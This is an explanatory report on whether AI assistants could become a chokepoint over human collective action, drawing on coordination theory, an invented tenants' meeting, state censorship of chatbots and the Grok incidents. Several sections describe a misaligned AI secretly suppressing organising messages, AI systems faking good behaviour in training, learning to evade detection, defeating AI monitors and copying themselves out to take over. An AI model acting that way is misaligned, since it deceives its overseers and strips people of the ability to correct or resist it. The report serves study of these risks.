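# AI assistants and agent platforms as a possible chokepoint over human coordination

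## What coordination needs and what AI intermediaries do

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a product that uses a language model to answer requests and may act for its user. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. Agents run on agent platforms, which also connect them to other services such as shops, calendars and messaging apps. An AI intermediary is an assistant or agent that stands between a person and the people, information or services they want to reach.

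People increasingly use AI assistants to search, write, sort mail, arrange meetings and buy things. In their position paper *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) predict that today's narrow agents will merge, as far as the user can tell, into a single "digital concierge" for most of what people now do online. If even half of this prediction comes true, a few intermediaries will handle a great many dealings between people, and whoever controls those intermediaries will have some say over which dealings go ahead. The controller could be a company or a government. In principle it could also be a misaligned AI, a system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, which might have reason to secretly stop people from organising against it. There is no known case of an AI doing this. Whether one could depends on what people need in order to act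 together and how much of that an intermediary handles.

### Acting together

Collective action is action that works only if enough people take part, such as a strike, a boycott, a protest or the joint shutdown of a system. Participants have to find one another, and each has to learn that others will act. They need a time and a plan, and they often have to move money or equipment.

Wanting the same thing is not enough for people to act together. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a mob of twenty facing one man with six bullets, whom they can overpower only if they coordinate. Goldstein uses the case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to suggest that humans might keep hostile AI systems divided, but the same logic applies when the mob is human. In a passage that *Understanding Riots* quotes, Schelling adds that a crowd must know where and when to meet, and also when to act. A leader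 can give the signal to act, but the authorities can often identify and remove a leader.

A coordination problem differs from the better-known free-rider problem, as Chwe (2001) explains in *Rational Ritual*. A free rider prefers to stay at home whatever others do, and only a change in incentives will get him to take part. In a coordination problem, each person wants to take part if others do, so nobody's motives need to change. People lack information about each other, and intermediaries handle information. Many real campaigns involve both problems, but Chwe points out that even a scheme for punishing free riders usually requires people to coordinate on joining it first.

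### The crowd of one hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is about how individual decisions add up. A person's participation threshold is the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. A teacher without tenure risks more by striking than a tenured colleague does, so she would probably wait for more people to strike first.

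Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot ends with one participant because nobody else will join a single rioter.

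F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people are acting now, F(n) will be acting at the next step, and the process stops at the first n for which F(n) = n. In the original crowd, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3, and so on until 100 people are acting. In the altered crowd, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the process stops with one person acting.

Blocking a message can have the same effect as changing the threshold did. Suppose the crowd is the original one, but the person with threshold 1 never hears about the window. He does nothing, the person with threshold 2 sees only one rioter, and nobody else joins. The effect depends heavily on who misses the news. If it is the person with threshold 80, 80 people still act. Stopping one early message can therefore stop a whole movement without changing anybody's mind.

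Granovetter chose an unusually fragile crowd, though. He calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, about 37 per cent of them will contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent will contain one instigator and nobody ready to follow. Over half therefore stall at zero or one rioter without any censorship, which makes a failed movement poor evidence that someone blocked it. Granovetter also assumed at first that everyone sees everyone else and weighs them equally. When he and his co-workers let friends count for more than strangers, the full riot of 100 most often shrank to a single rioter. The stalled riot, when it grew at all, rarely got beyond five or ten.

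Real people are also less consistent than these. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a little randomness, so that a person sometimes joins too early or hangs back too long. They used a more realistic crowd whose thresholds cluster around 25 in a bell curve. With perfectly consistent people, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With an average error rate of 3 per cent, the cascades reached all 100 people within 25 rounds, and all 1,000 people in a larger group within 10. Groups of ten stayed hard to predict. (The result does not carry over to the evenly spread crowd, where randomness made the outcome more predictable without bringing everyone in.)

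This correction is serious because, in a large and willing population, someone will probably bridge the gap left by one lost message. A lost message can still stop a small group, and most movements start as small groups. A system that filtered every message could also reopen the gap each time it closed by chance, a case that Macy and Evtushenko did not simulate.

### Knowing that others know

Unlike Granovetter's rioters, people planning a strike or a meeting mostly cannot watch each other act, because nobody has acted yet. Each person has to judge what the others will do from what the others know.

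In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class already knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chwe argues that people create common knowledge all the time, and that for two people eye contact is enough. He imagines two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement invites them for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Both may hear the invitation and still stay on the bus, because neither can tell whether the other heard.

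In Chwe's everyday example, an email copied openly to a list and one sent by blind copy deliver identical words, but only the open copy shows each recipient who else has it. His political example is from Egypt, where major riots followed Anwar el-Sadat's attempt to raise the price of bread in 1977. Afterwards the government gradually shrank the loaves and quietly mixed in cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf was smaller, but they could not be sure how many others had noticed. Consistent with these examples, *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game*, which reports two experimental studies with 4,111 participants, found that common knowledge raised cooperation in a game where the group had to reach a minimum contribution.

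When an assistant gives each user a private digest of the day's messages, an email openly copied to a group becomes more like a blind copy. Each user learns what the message said but may not learn that the others received it. This can happen without ill intent, because a digest is meant to condense messages for one reader. People who already know each other well have some protection. In a 1996 working paper, Chwe showed that close-knit groups generate the common knowledge that collective action needs, and concluded that the classic bandwagon models overstate how fragile such action is.

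Fear makes the guessing harder. Kuran (1989) observes in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of being false. They leave out the likely effect on the government, because one person's stand changes almost nothing.

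In one of Kuran's examples, the government has unanimous public support. If people expect more than 20 per cent to side with the opposition, support for the opposition climbs until everyone has switched. If they expect less than 20 per cent, it falls back to nothing. The outcomes differ only because of what people expect, since private opinion is the same in both.

Kuran's historical evidence is that almost nobody foresees such collapses. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their discontent misled one another about the chances of a revolt. Because hidden discontent shows itself fully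 only after the revolt, the theory explains surprises better than it predicts them. Still, it implies that an intermediary able to hold down people's estimate of how many others agree with them could keep a discontented population looking content, even to its own members.

### A tenants' meeting

In an invented case, Joan lives in a block of sixty flats whose landlord has announced a 15 per cent rent rise. Most tenants would refuse to pay it if enough others refused too. Joan decides to call a meeting and asks her AI assistant to help.

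Joan's assistant first *finds* the rules on rent increases, a tenants' association two streets away, and the addresses of neighbours who have written to her before. Then it *drafts* the invitation. Joan has noted that four households have already promised to come. For a neighbour with a threshold of four, who will come only if four others do, this is the most important information in the invitation, but the draft would still read well if the assistant cut it for brevity.

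At the other end, the neighbours' assistants *summarise* the invitation, perhaps as "a neighbour suggests a get-together about the building". They *rank* it against the morning's other messages, and may place it below a parcel notice. Scheduling agents compare calendars and *schedule* the meeting for Thursday week, two days after the deadline for objecting to the rise. Finally, an agent collects five pounds from each household and *pays* to book the church hall, unless a security check holds up the payment.

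Now suppose that nobody has promised anything yet. Joan will go alone if she must, and Mr Pike on the second floor will go if one other person does. A couple upstairs will go if they hear that two others are going. Mr Pike's assistant files the invitation under building notices, where he does not look, so the couple hear of only one person going and stay in. Joan sits alone in the hall and concludes that her neighbours do not mind the increase, and when they hear that nobody else came, they conclude the same about each other.

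A clumsy ranking rule or selective blocking could produce all of this. Selective blocking means refusing, delaying, altering or leaving out some messages or answers while the service otherwise works normally. Someone who wanted to stop the tenants from organising would have little reason to block Joan's grumbles to her sister, which only state an opinion. They would block the invitation because it has collective-action potential, meaning that it helps people organise. Chwe observes that governments similarly aim their censorship at mass meetings, publications, flags and even graffiti, which let people see what others have seen.

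### When an intermediary is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is something that an activity must go through, that has only poor substitutes, and that someone can close or narrow. Popularity alone is not enough, so a busy road with two good parallel roads is not a chokepoint.

Joan's block clearly fails the first two tests. She can put a notice in the stairwell or knock on fifty-nine doors, and the notice creates common knowledge, since everyone who reads it knows that the neighbours walk past it too. The answer changes if the landlord owns buildings in nine cities, because tenants in different cities share no stairwell and may have no way to find each other except by searching and writing through the tools they use for everything else.

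Substitutes can also get worse over time. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to find it harder to leave a general-purpose agent than a website, because the agent will have learned its user's habits over years and a new one would serve them less well. Some platforms already make it harder for users to bypass them. Kapoor and colleagues cite eBay, which detects and prohibits users' attempts to exchange contact details through its service.

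A chokepoint can be closed only if someone is in a position to close it. No single party can do so if the sixty households use a dozen unrelated assistants, but one perhaps could if the dozen brands all run on the same underlying model. Closure can also be partial. Friction, meaning added cost or effort that deters most people without making coordination impossible, can be enough when it falls on the few who would have acted first.

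How much an intermediary can narrow coordination also depends on whether it gives advice or carries messages. When Joan asks an assistant how to organise a meeting, it may refuse or give weak advice, but she can see its answer and can ask a friend, try a rival product or write the invitation herself. When an assistant condenses her invitation for Mr Pike, she does not see the version he receives, and he has no reason to wonder about her original because he never saw it.

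Kapoor and colleagues make a related distinction between neutral intermediaries, which pass everything along regardless of content, and constitutive ones, which shape a relationship by determining what can happen within it. A telephone line is close to neutral, but a digest cannot be, because making one requires choosing what to leave out. Switching to a competitor, the usual remedy, is also less effective when an intermediary carries messages between people. Mr Pike's assistant filed Joan's invitation under building notices, and she can replace only her own.

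## The view that a misaligned AI could use intermediaries to prevent resistance

A careless filing rule was enough to empty Joan's meeting. A misaligned AI that controlled the assistants of a whole country could do the same thing deliberately to anyone who tried to organise against it. People might then lose the means to resist before they had agreed that there was anything to resist. The argument for this is strongest in six steps:

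1. *Resistance needs coordination.* One person who stops using an AI system changes very little. To stop a system that runs across many companies and countries, many people have to act at about the same time, and most will act only if they expect others to.
2. *Coordination passes through AI intermediaries.* People find allies, write to them, read their replies and arrange to meet through assistants and agents.
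3. *Few independent systems supply these intermediaries.* Many brands run on a handful of underlying models, so an unintended aim in one model would be present in a large share of all exchanges.
4. *Those systems can tell organising from other talk and hold it back.* People could complain as much as they liked, while the messages that would help them act together arrived late, watered down or in the wrong folder.
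5. *Nobody would notice in time.* Each person would see a quiet mailbox and conclude that the others did not care.
6. *Substitutes would not suffice.* Leaflets and meetings in person would still exist, but they would reach too few people too slowly.

This list is a reconstruction, and none of the writers it draws on states every part of it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI to mediate much of people's culture and doubt that people would notice and coordinate in time, but their argument does not require a small number of suppliers or deliberate blocking of coordination. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes AI systems acting together against people, but does not include a step in which they stop people from organising.

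Some steps in the argument describe the present and others are forecasts. The claim that resistance needs coordination is about people in general, as in Schelling's example of the mob, so it already applies today. There are exceptions, since a manager who can switch off a data centre can act alone, and the more people who can do this, the less anyone has to coordinate. Market data can establish how few suppliers there are now. Some coordination already passes through assistants, but the argument relies on a forecast that most of it will, including the kind that would threaten an AI. Researchers can already test whether a model recognises a call to action. It is a forecast that a model would withhold one for its own purposes, that nobody would notice in time, and that substitutes would fall short.

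The six steps describe what an AI could do with a chokepoint, but the argument also depends on the unstated assumptions that some AI would want to do it and that its copies in many different products would act alike.

An argument with six steps can be weaker than it feels. If each step were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold would be about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). At 90 per cent each, it would be about 53 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has estimated the real ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a catastrophe scenario does not automatically support the whole pathway.

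### A strong version and a weak version

In the strong version of the argument, control of the chokepoint is enough to disempower people. In the weak version, it removes a safeguard, and the AI disempowers people through other means, such as weapons, money or control of infrastructure.

The difficulty with the strong version is that an AI that could only hold back messages would leave governments, armies and company boards with everything they had before. Similarly, even if nobody comes to Joan's meeting, the landlord still needs the tenants to pay the higher rent, and he needs courts and bailiffs if they refuse.

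Governments and armies also depend on people coordinating with one another. A minister's order has an effect because officials expect one another to carry it out, and a soldier obeys partly because he expects the rest of the unit to obey. If the same few AI systems summarised the intelligence reports, drafted the orders and passed them down, whoever controlled those systems could stall or redirect a state's actions. But this requires ministries and armies to depend on AI intermediaries as heavily as ordinary users do, and to have let their other channels of communication deteriorate. That is a much larger forecast than the one about ordinary users alone.

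The weak version requires less than the strong one. It requires that some other process is taking power away from people and that they would otherwise have stopped it by acting together. The interference would not have to be complete, because a delay could be enough if the other process were moving fast. Published accounts of how people might lose power to AI mostly fit this version, if they fit either.

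### Losing influence without a betrayal

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well so far because these systems need people. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has more reason to educate them and give them a say than one that depends on oil revenue. Police and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI systems take over the work, the fighting and the production of taxable wealth, this dependence weakens, and people lose the influence that came with it. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies, governments and individuals adopt AI when it is cheaper or better, and those who refuse fall behind.

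Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily see what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Their main reason is that a loss in one area spreads to the others. For example, if people try to protect their wages by law, the companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on changing the law and public opinion. They add that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which "might make coordination amongst humans more difficult".

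They also suggest why people might not opt out. As more news, entertainment and conversation pass through AI systems, anyone who avoids those systems misses more. Some parts of culture might become unreachable without an AI, much as people now need a lawyer to deal with the legal system. If people did organise, a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict the unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government, so revolution would no longer be available as a last resort.

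This supports the weak version, in which the loss of coordination is one cause among several. The support is limited because Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and incentives and do not measure whether organising has become harder. Their account also differs from the six steps in a basic way, because it does not require any AI to scheme. In their view, if organising did become harder, that could be a side effect of what companies and governments wanted anyway.

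The chokepoint is less important than it first looks because people may lose their leverage anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen to unions once employers can use AI instead of workers. If they are right, even a perfectly organised strike might cost an employer nothing, and an AI would gain little by preventing it. Blocking coordination would matter most while people already organise through assistants but governments and employers still need their labour, taxes and obedience. The longer people take to rely on assistants, the shorter this period will be, and it may never arrive.

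### Takeover by AI systems acting together

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, described a more abrupt scenario in a 2023 talk. He imagined a world in which AI systems already run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few humans understand the most important domains, and people rely mostly on other AI systems to detect and correct bad behaviour. Those systems would oppose a single misbehaving system or alert people to it, so the main danger is that all the most capable systems might share the same fault.

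Christiano offered two possible reasons why AI systems might want to take over. Developers may train a system by measuring the results of its actions and rewarding good measurements, and the surest way to a high score could then be to seize control of the measuring. Or a system may come to care about something arbitrary, and behave well during training only so that training does not change it. Either would supply the premise about motive that the six steps leave out, though he presented both only as plausible.

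Such systems would resemble Granovetter's rioters. An AI that expects the others to stay in line has no reason to rebel, since they would crush it, but one that expects them to rebel has a reason to join in. A war could set off a rebellion by making problems harder for people to detect. So could a few early defections, each of which would make human control look weaker to the remaining AIs. Christiano was therefore worried about coordination among the AIs. Human organising plays little part in his account, except that people find it harder to understand events and intervene. He gave conclusions of this kind a probability of "tens of percent".

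One part of the talk bears on whether people would notice selective blocking. If developers catch a system in a minor offence and train against it, the system may learn to behave, or it may learn to avoid only the offences that people catch. Christiano said it was unclear which it would learn. Training might therefore turn an assistant that clumsily suppressed tenants' meetings into one that suppressed them without being caught. Christiano also expected that, if the problem was real, experiments would probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

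Using AI systems to monitor other AI systems is an uncertain safeguard. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models one way it can fail. In the model, monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so it loses a fraction σq on average. An aligned AI gives up a share xₐ of its resources to benefit humans. Misaligned AIs spread whenever σq is smaller than xₐ, because they then lose less than aligned AIs do. If the monitors come from the same AI population, some of them are misaligned too, and q falls from q₀ to q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned share of the population.

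Suppose that the monitors would catch 80 per cent of offenders if every monitor were aligned, that they confiscate half of an offender's resources, and that an aligned AI gives up 20 per cent of its own. If z is the share of AIs that are misaligned, the average penalty is 0.4(1 − z). While fewer than half of the AIs are misaligned, the penalty is above 0.2 and the misaligned ones die out. Once more than half are misaligned, they take over. The numbers are invented and the model is very simple, but it suggests that a check against blocking by assistants is less useful if it relies on models that might have the same fault as the assistants.

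Christiano has since become more specific about timing. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover within the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that, in lectures in Toronto the same month, Christiano called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that an American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

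These are one expert's judgements about takeover by any route, so they don't specifically support a route through consumer assistants. In the scenario he described to Patel, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the US government. An AI in that position could presumably interfere with email and phone calls whether or not anybody used an assistant. But it would have reached that position by breaking into computers, and any power to block human organising would be a result of the takeover.

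The remedy he proposes, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. This would require coordination among a few companies and governments rather than a mass movement. Their leaders can meet in person, so filtering the public's messages would obstruct them only indirectly, by weakening public pressure for a pause.

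One argument that AI could take over is based on the number of AIs and deliberately excludes subtle manipulation. Takeover here means literal defeat, with people dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. By one rough calculation, the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. If that many capable workers acted together against people, they could earn money, recruit human allies and develop weapons without needing to control what anyone read.

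Even in this case, human coordination would matter until the AIs had secured computers of their own, because people who understood the threat could shut down or attack the places where most of the servers were. The AIs would therefore have a reason to hide their intentions and to slow down anyone who was raising the alarm. The weak version probably fits this scenario best, since the AIs would have a motive and a deadline, and the blocking would not need to last. An AI might not need to block anything, since reading people's plans through their assistants would give it a large advantage.

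### Taking back what people have delegated

Joan can turn off her assistant tonight and sort her own mail, so she has delegated a task without losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep their decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By their definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back.

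Most of the reply comes from the same two writers. In their view, a right to reverse the delegation matters only if people can exercise it in practice. A hospital may have the right to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so because the staff who knew how to manage without it have left. When the system spans many organisations, stopping it may require them to act together. A society can keep its equipment and expertise but be unable to mobilise them. Safeguards that look separate can also fail together if they all depend on the same communications.

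Revoking at scale is thus itself a coordination problem. If Joan cancels her subscription, she loses a useful service and the provider loses only one customer. The provider would have to listen if half the country cancelled in the same week, but each person would want to know that the others would cancel too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a formal version of this problem. In its model, when an AI needs an input that any of several identical human groups can sell to it, each group ends up with only its "disagreement payoff", which is what it would have had with no deal.

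For example, three towns might each be able to supply an AI with electricity. If one town demands a better deal, the AI buys from another, and the towns underbid each other until none gains anything from the sale. They have leverage only if they bargain together, which would make the humans the chokepoint. An AI that could keep the towns from reaching an agreement would keep its electricity cheap without threatening anyone.

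The reply is a good one, but it has limits, because people set up institutions partly so that they do not have to coordinate afresh each time. A parliament of a few hundred members who sit in one building can revoke a permission on behalf of millions. Sienicki and Sienicki point to independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed procedures for switching over, all of which make revocation easier. They also note that automatic limits can halt a system before anyone understands what is wrong with it, and such limits work without a campaign. The reply is most convincing where these arrangements are missing or run on the same AI systems whose permissions people want to revoke.

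It would also be hard for an AI to disempower people permanently by blocking alone. People whose campaign fails one year can be followed by others who try again the next, perhaps by other means, so the AI would have to stop every serious attempt for as long as people still had anything to bargain with. In the weak version, the AI may need to succeed only once, at the right moment.

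## The view that the main danger is the companies and governments behind the assistants

The argument about a misaligned AI depends on a system having an aim that nobody gave it. A simpler possibility is that a company or government orders an assistant to interfere with coordination. Every assistant has a provider that decides how it behaves, and every provider answers to at least one government. If invitations to a strike began to disappear from people's digests, providers and governments would be the obvious suspects, because they could arrange it with methods they already use. They also have a record of controlling what assistants tell people.

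### Three places where control enters

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques developers use to keep models safe would work just as well for censorship. Training that makes a model refuse to explain how to make a bomb can also make it withhold a historical fact or a political opinion.

Developers first *filter the training data*, the enormous body of text a model learns from, to remove what they don't want it to learn. They use lists of words and websites, or a classifier, which is a model trained to recognise a kind of content. The finished model cannot repeat a fact that was not in its training data unless somebody supplies it later.

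The next stage is *training on preferences or written rules*. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. In another, the developer writes principles and the model learns to revise its answers to fit them. Whoever chooses the people or edits the principles can bias the model's answers.

*Instructions and filters at the time of use* need no retraining. The provider places a hidden text, the system prompt, before each conversation, and may also run classifiers over the questions and answers. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw Yi-large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

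Ball and Hackemann compare the three stages as follows:

| Stage | Access needed | Computing cost | Ease of change | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The whole training pipeline | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Training on preferences or rules | The model's weights (its learned parameters) | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent, though more training or clever prompts can undo it |
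| Instructions and filters at time of use | The running service | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

Control over which facts a model learns in training is the deepest kind, and probably the least useful for stopping people from organising. A model that has never read about a massacre cannot describe it, but an assistant summarising Joan's invitation can read there the date and the four households that have committed. It would leave those details out only if it had been trained or instructed to, and the provider can add an instruction in an afternoon.

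Filtered text can affect models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models hold back on some subjects when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text in that language. They also suggest that a provider might apply the strictest government's rules to all its users, because a separate version for each country would cost more.

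### What China requires

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public on the mainland. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or undermines social stability. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating or transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, providers must act against the user, keep the records and report it. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

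Social mobilisation is close to this report's subject, human coordination, though the phrase describes a service rather than a message. The Chinese government evidently cares whether a chatbot could help people act together, as well as whether it criticises the Communist Party. Woo (2025) reports in *China is worried AI threatens party rule* that Beijing fears AI could threaten the Party's hold on power.

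TC260, a national standards committee, turned these duties into a test. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) requires a provider to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The provider draws at least 300 from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other topics, so the model has to block selectively and would fail if it refused every question that mentioned politics.

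The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard in force since November 2025, keeps those minimum numbers and calls for monthly updates. The question sets used in practice appear to be far larger. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the internet regulator makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline. About half of the questions to be declined concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

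The controls also reach users outside China. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots the same questions in Simplified Chinese, using accounts located in New York. When a question touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule or the current leaders, the chatbots gave the government's authorised wording.

This is good evidence that a state can impose political controls on a whole industry of assistants, but weaker evidence about the secret blocking that emptied Joan's meeting. China publishes its rules, so a user who meets a refusal can guess the reason and knows that other users get the same refusal. The rules deal mainly with what a model writes and contain no instruction to withhold some of people's private mail. Repression also creates a technical problem, which a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) calls the "authoritarian data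 problem". People who fear punishment censor themselves or write in code, which leaves the censor's models with fewer examples of dissent to learn from.

### Grok in 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. No government ordered the change, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company statement reproduced by IT-Online. Grok began to bring up a supposed white genocide in South Africa. Users noticed almost at once because Grok was posting in public, and xAI had published an explanation by 16 May. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, and Neowin pointed out that xAI did not disclose who it was.

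The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change once before, after Grok briefly censored some of its sources in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

A worse failure came less than two months after the May promises. Late on 7 July, an update accidentally brought old instructions back into use, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Staff noticed the next morning, and the update had been live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. One of the instructions that xAI blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically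 correct". The software developer Simon Willison searched xAI's published prompt history for that text and did not find it. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), American lawmakers asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place.

These episodes matter for a chokepoint partly because they took so few people. If xAI's account of the May incident is right, a single employee changed what a widely used assistant told the public, against company policy and in the middle of the night. Anyone asking who controls an assistant may therefore need to look at individuals within the company, rather than the company as a whole.

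The control over Grok was also crude. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt, but that the problem was in the underlying model. This fits Ball and Hackemann's description of prompts as easy to change but superficial.

The speed of discovery offers only limited reassurance, because people noticed the problem when Grok added something outrageous to public posts. An instruction to leave Joan's meeting out of sixty private digests would have left no visible evidence for anyone to capture.

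### Agents that answer to a platform

A provider can gain this kind of control without any political aim. Kapoor and colleagues expect most agents to be platform agents, which large internet companies control and design in their own interest. Such an agent stands between the user and everyone else, and the company profits from both sides.

They expect this to worsen several existing problems. Today's advertising systems rely on statistics about millions of people and barely influence any one of them. An agent that handles someone's mail, shopping and searches would have as much information about that person as a close friend does, and the company could use it to influence them individually. Companies could also design agents to work best with other agents from the same company, so anyone who switched to another company's agent would find it harder to deal with people who stayed. And people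 now get their news from several sources, whereas an agent that browses for them chooses what they see and how to present it.

Agents affect organising most directly by changing how platforms enforce their rules. A social network usually removes a post after someone has written it, whereas an agent can decline to write or send it. Kapoor and colleagues concede that skilled users can trick models into breaking such rules, but they think the rules would constrain most ordinary users, whether or not the rules are legitimate.

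These predictions are based on companies' incentives, which are mainly financial. A platform gains by favouring its own products and advertisers, but it has no obvious interest in whether sixty households pay a higher rent. It would have an interest in hindering a boycott of itself, a campaign to regulate it, or an attempt to get a million users to leave in the same week. It might also block other campaigns to please the government of a country where it wants to do business. Companies acting for themselves are a narrower threat than governments, although the campaigns they would most want to stop include those that could restrain them.

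Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative, the *agent advocate*, which represents only its user, as a lawyer should represent a client. It would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. If Mr Pike had one, it might still file Joan's invitation under building notices, but he could see this and change the rule. They also hope that advocates would take over some of the work that makes joint action by users tiresome. To make this possible, they want publicly available models and computing power, common technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out. Whether platforms may shut them out is already disputed.

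They admit that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, that many people will prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, and that a company selling advocates could later become a platform itself. Running a model at home does not guarantee independence from companies and governments either. China's 2025 standard requires models on users' own devices to check generated content against keyword lists and to update those lists whenever the device is online.

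### Secret loyalties

An owner who wanted to avoid a scandal like Grok's would need to hide their control over the assistant. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users or an institution while working for somebody else. In its scenario, the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. He replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then has those systems build the next generation to be secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, until armies and ministries are using systems whose secret loyalty no auditor has detected.

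In April 2025 Forethought judged that this would be very difficult to do unnoticed, because it took a great deal of technical work and the deceptions that developers could train into models at the time were basic and easy to discover. This judgement becomes weaker as AI systems take over more of the development, because fewer engineers are involved who might notice. Detection may also improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its model and training data.

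Forethought is concerned with seizing a state, for which the executive needs AI systems more capable than the best human experts. One of its scenarios is about coordination and needs much less capable AI. In it, most officers in an army have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack the adviser and have it tell all the officers at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, so officers who would have resisted together each do nothing. This reverses Kuran's mechanism, because the intermediary inflates people's estimate of how many others have joined. The plot also depends on the army using a single supplier, so Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several.

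### How far this is a rival to the misaligned-AI view

A provider might build a filter that recognises calls to act and connect it to everybody's mail digest without being stopped or punished. If a misaligned AI later came to run the service or write its updates, it would only have to change what the filter caught. Forethought raises a similar possibility for coups. A leader might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and hold it until those systems took it from him.

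Secret loyalties make such an inheritance easier. To protect his secret, the executive has to keep auditors away from the model and its training data, but an audit that could find the aim he hid in the model might also find one he did not put there. Without audits, he would have no independent way to check whether systems built to deceive everyone else were also deceiving him.

However, an owner who uses an assistant to control people has a strong reason to keep control of the assistant, and may well inspect it more closely than a careless owner would. The TC260 document that sets China's refusal tests also urges caution towards AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The 2025 standard requires providers to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a model misbehave.

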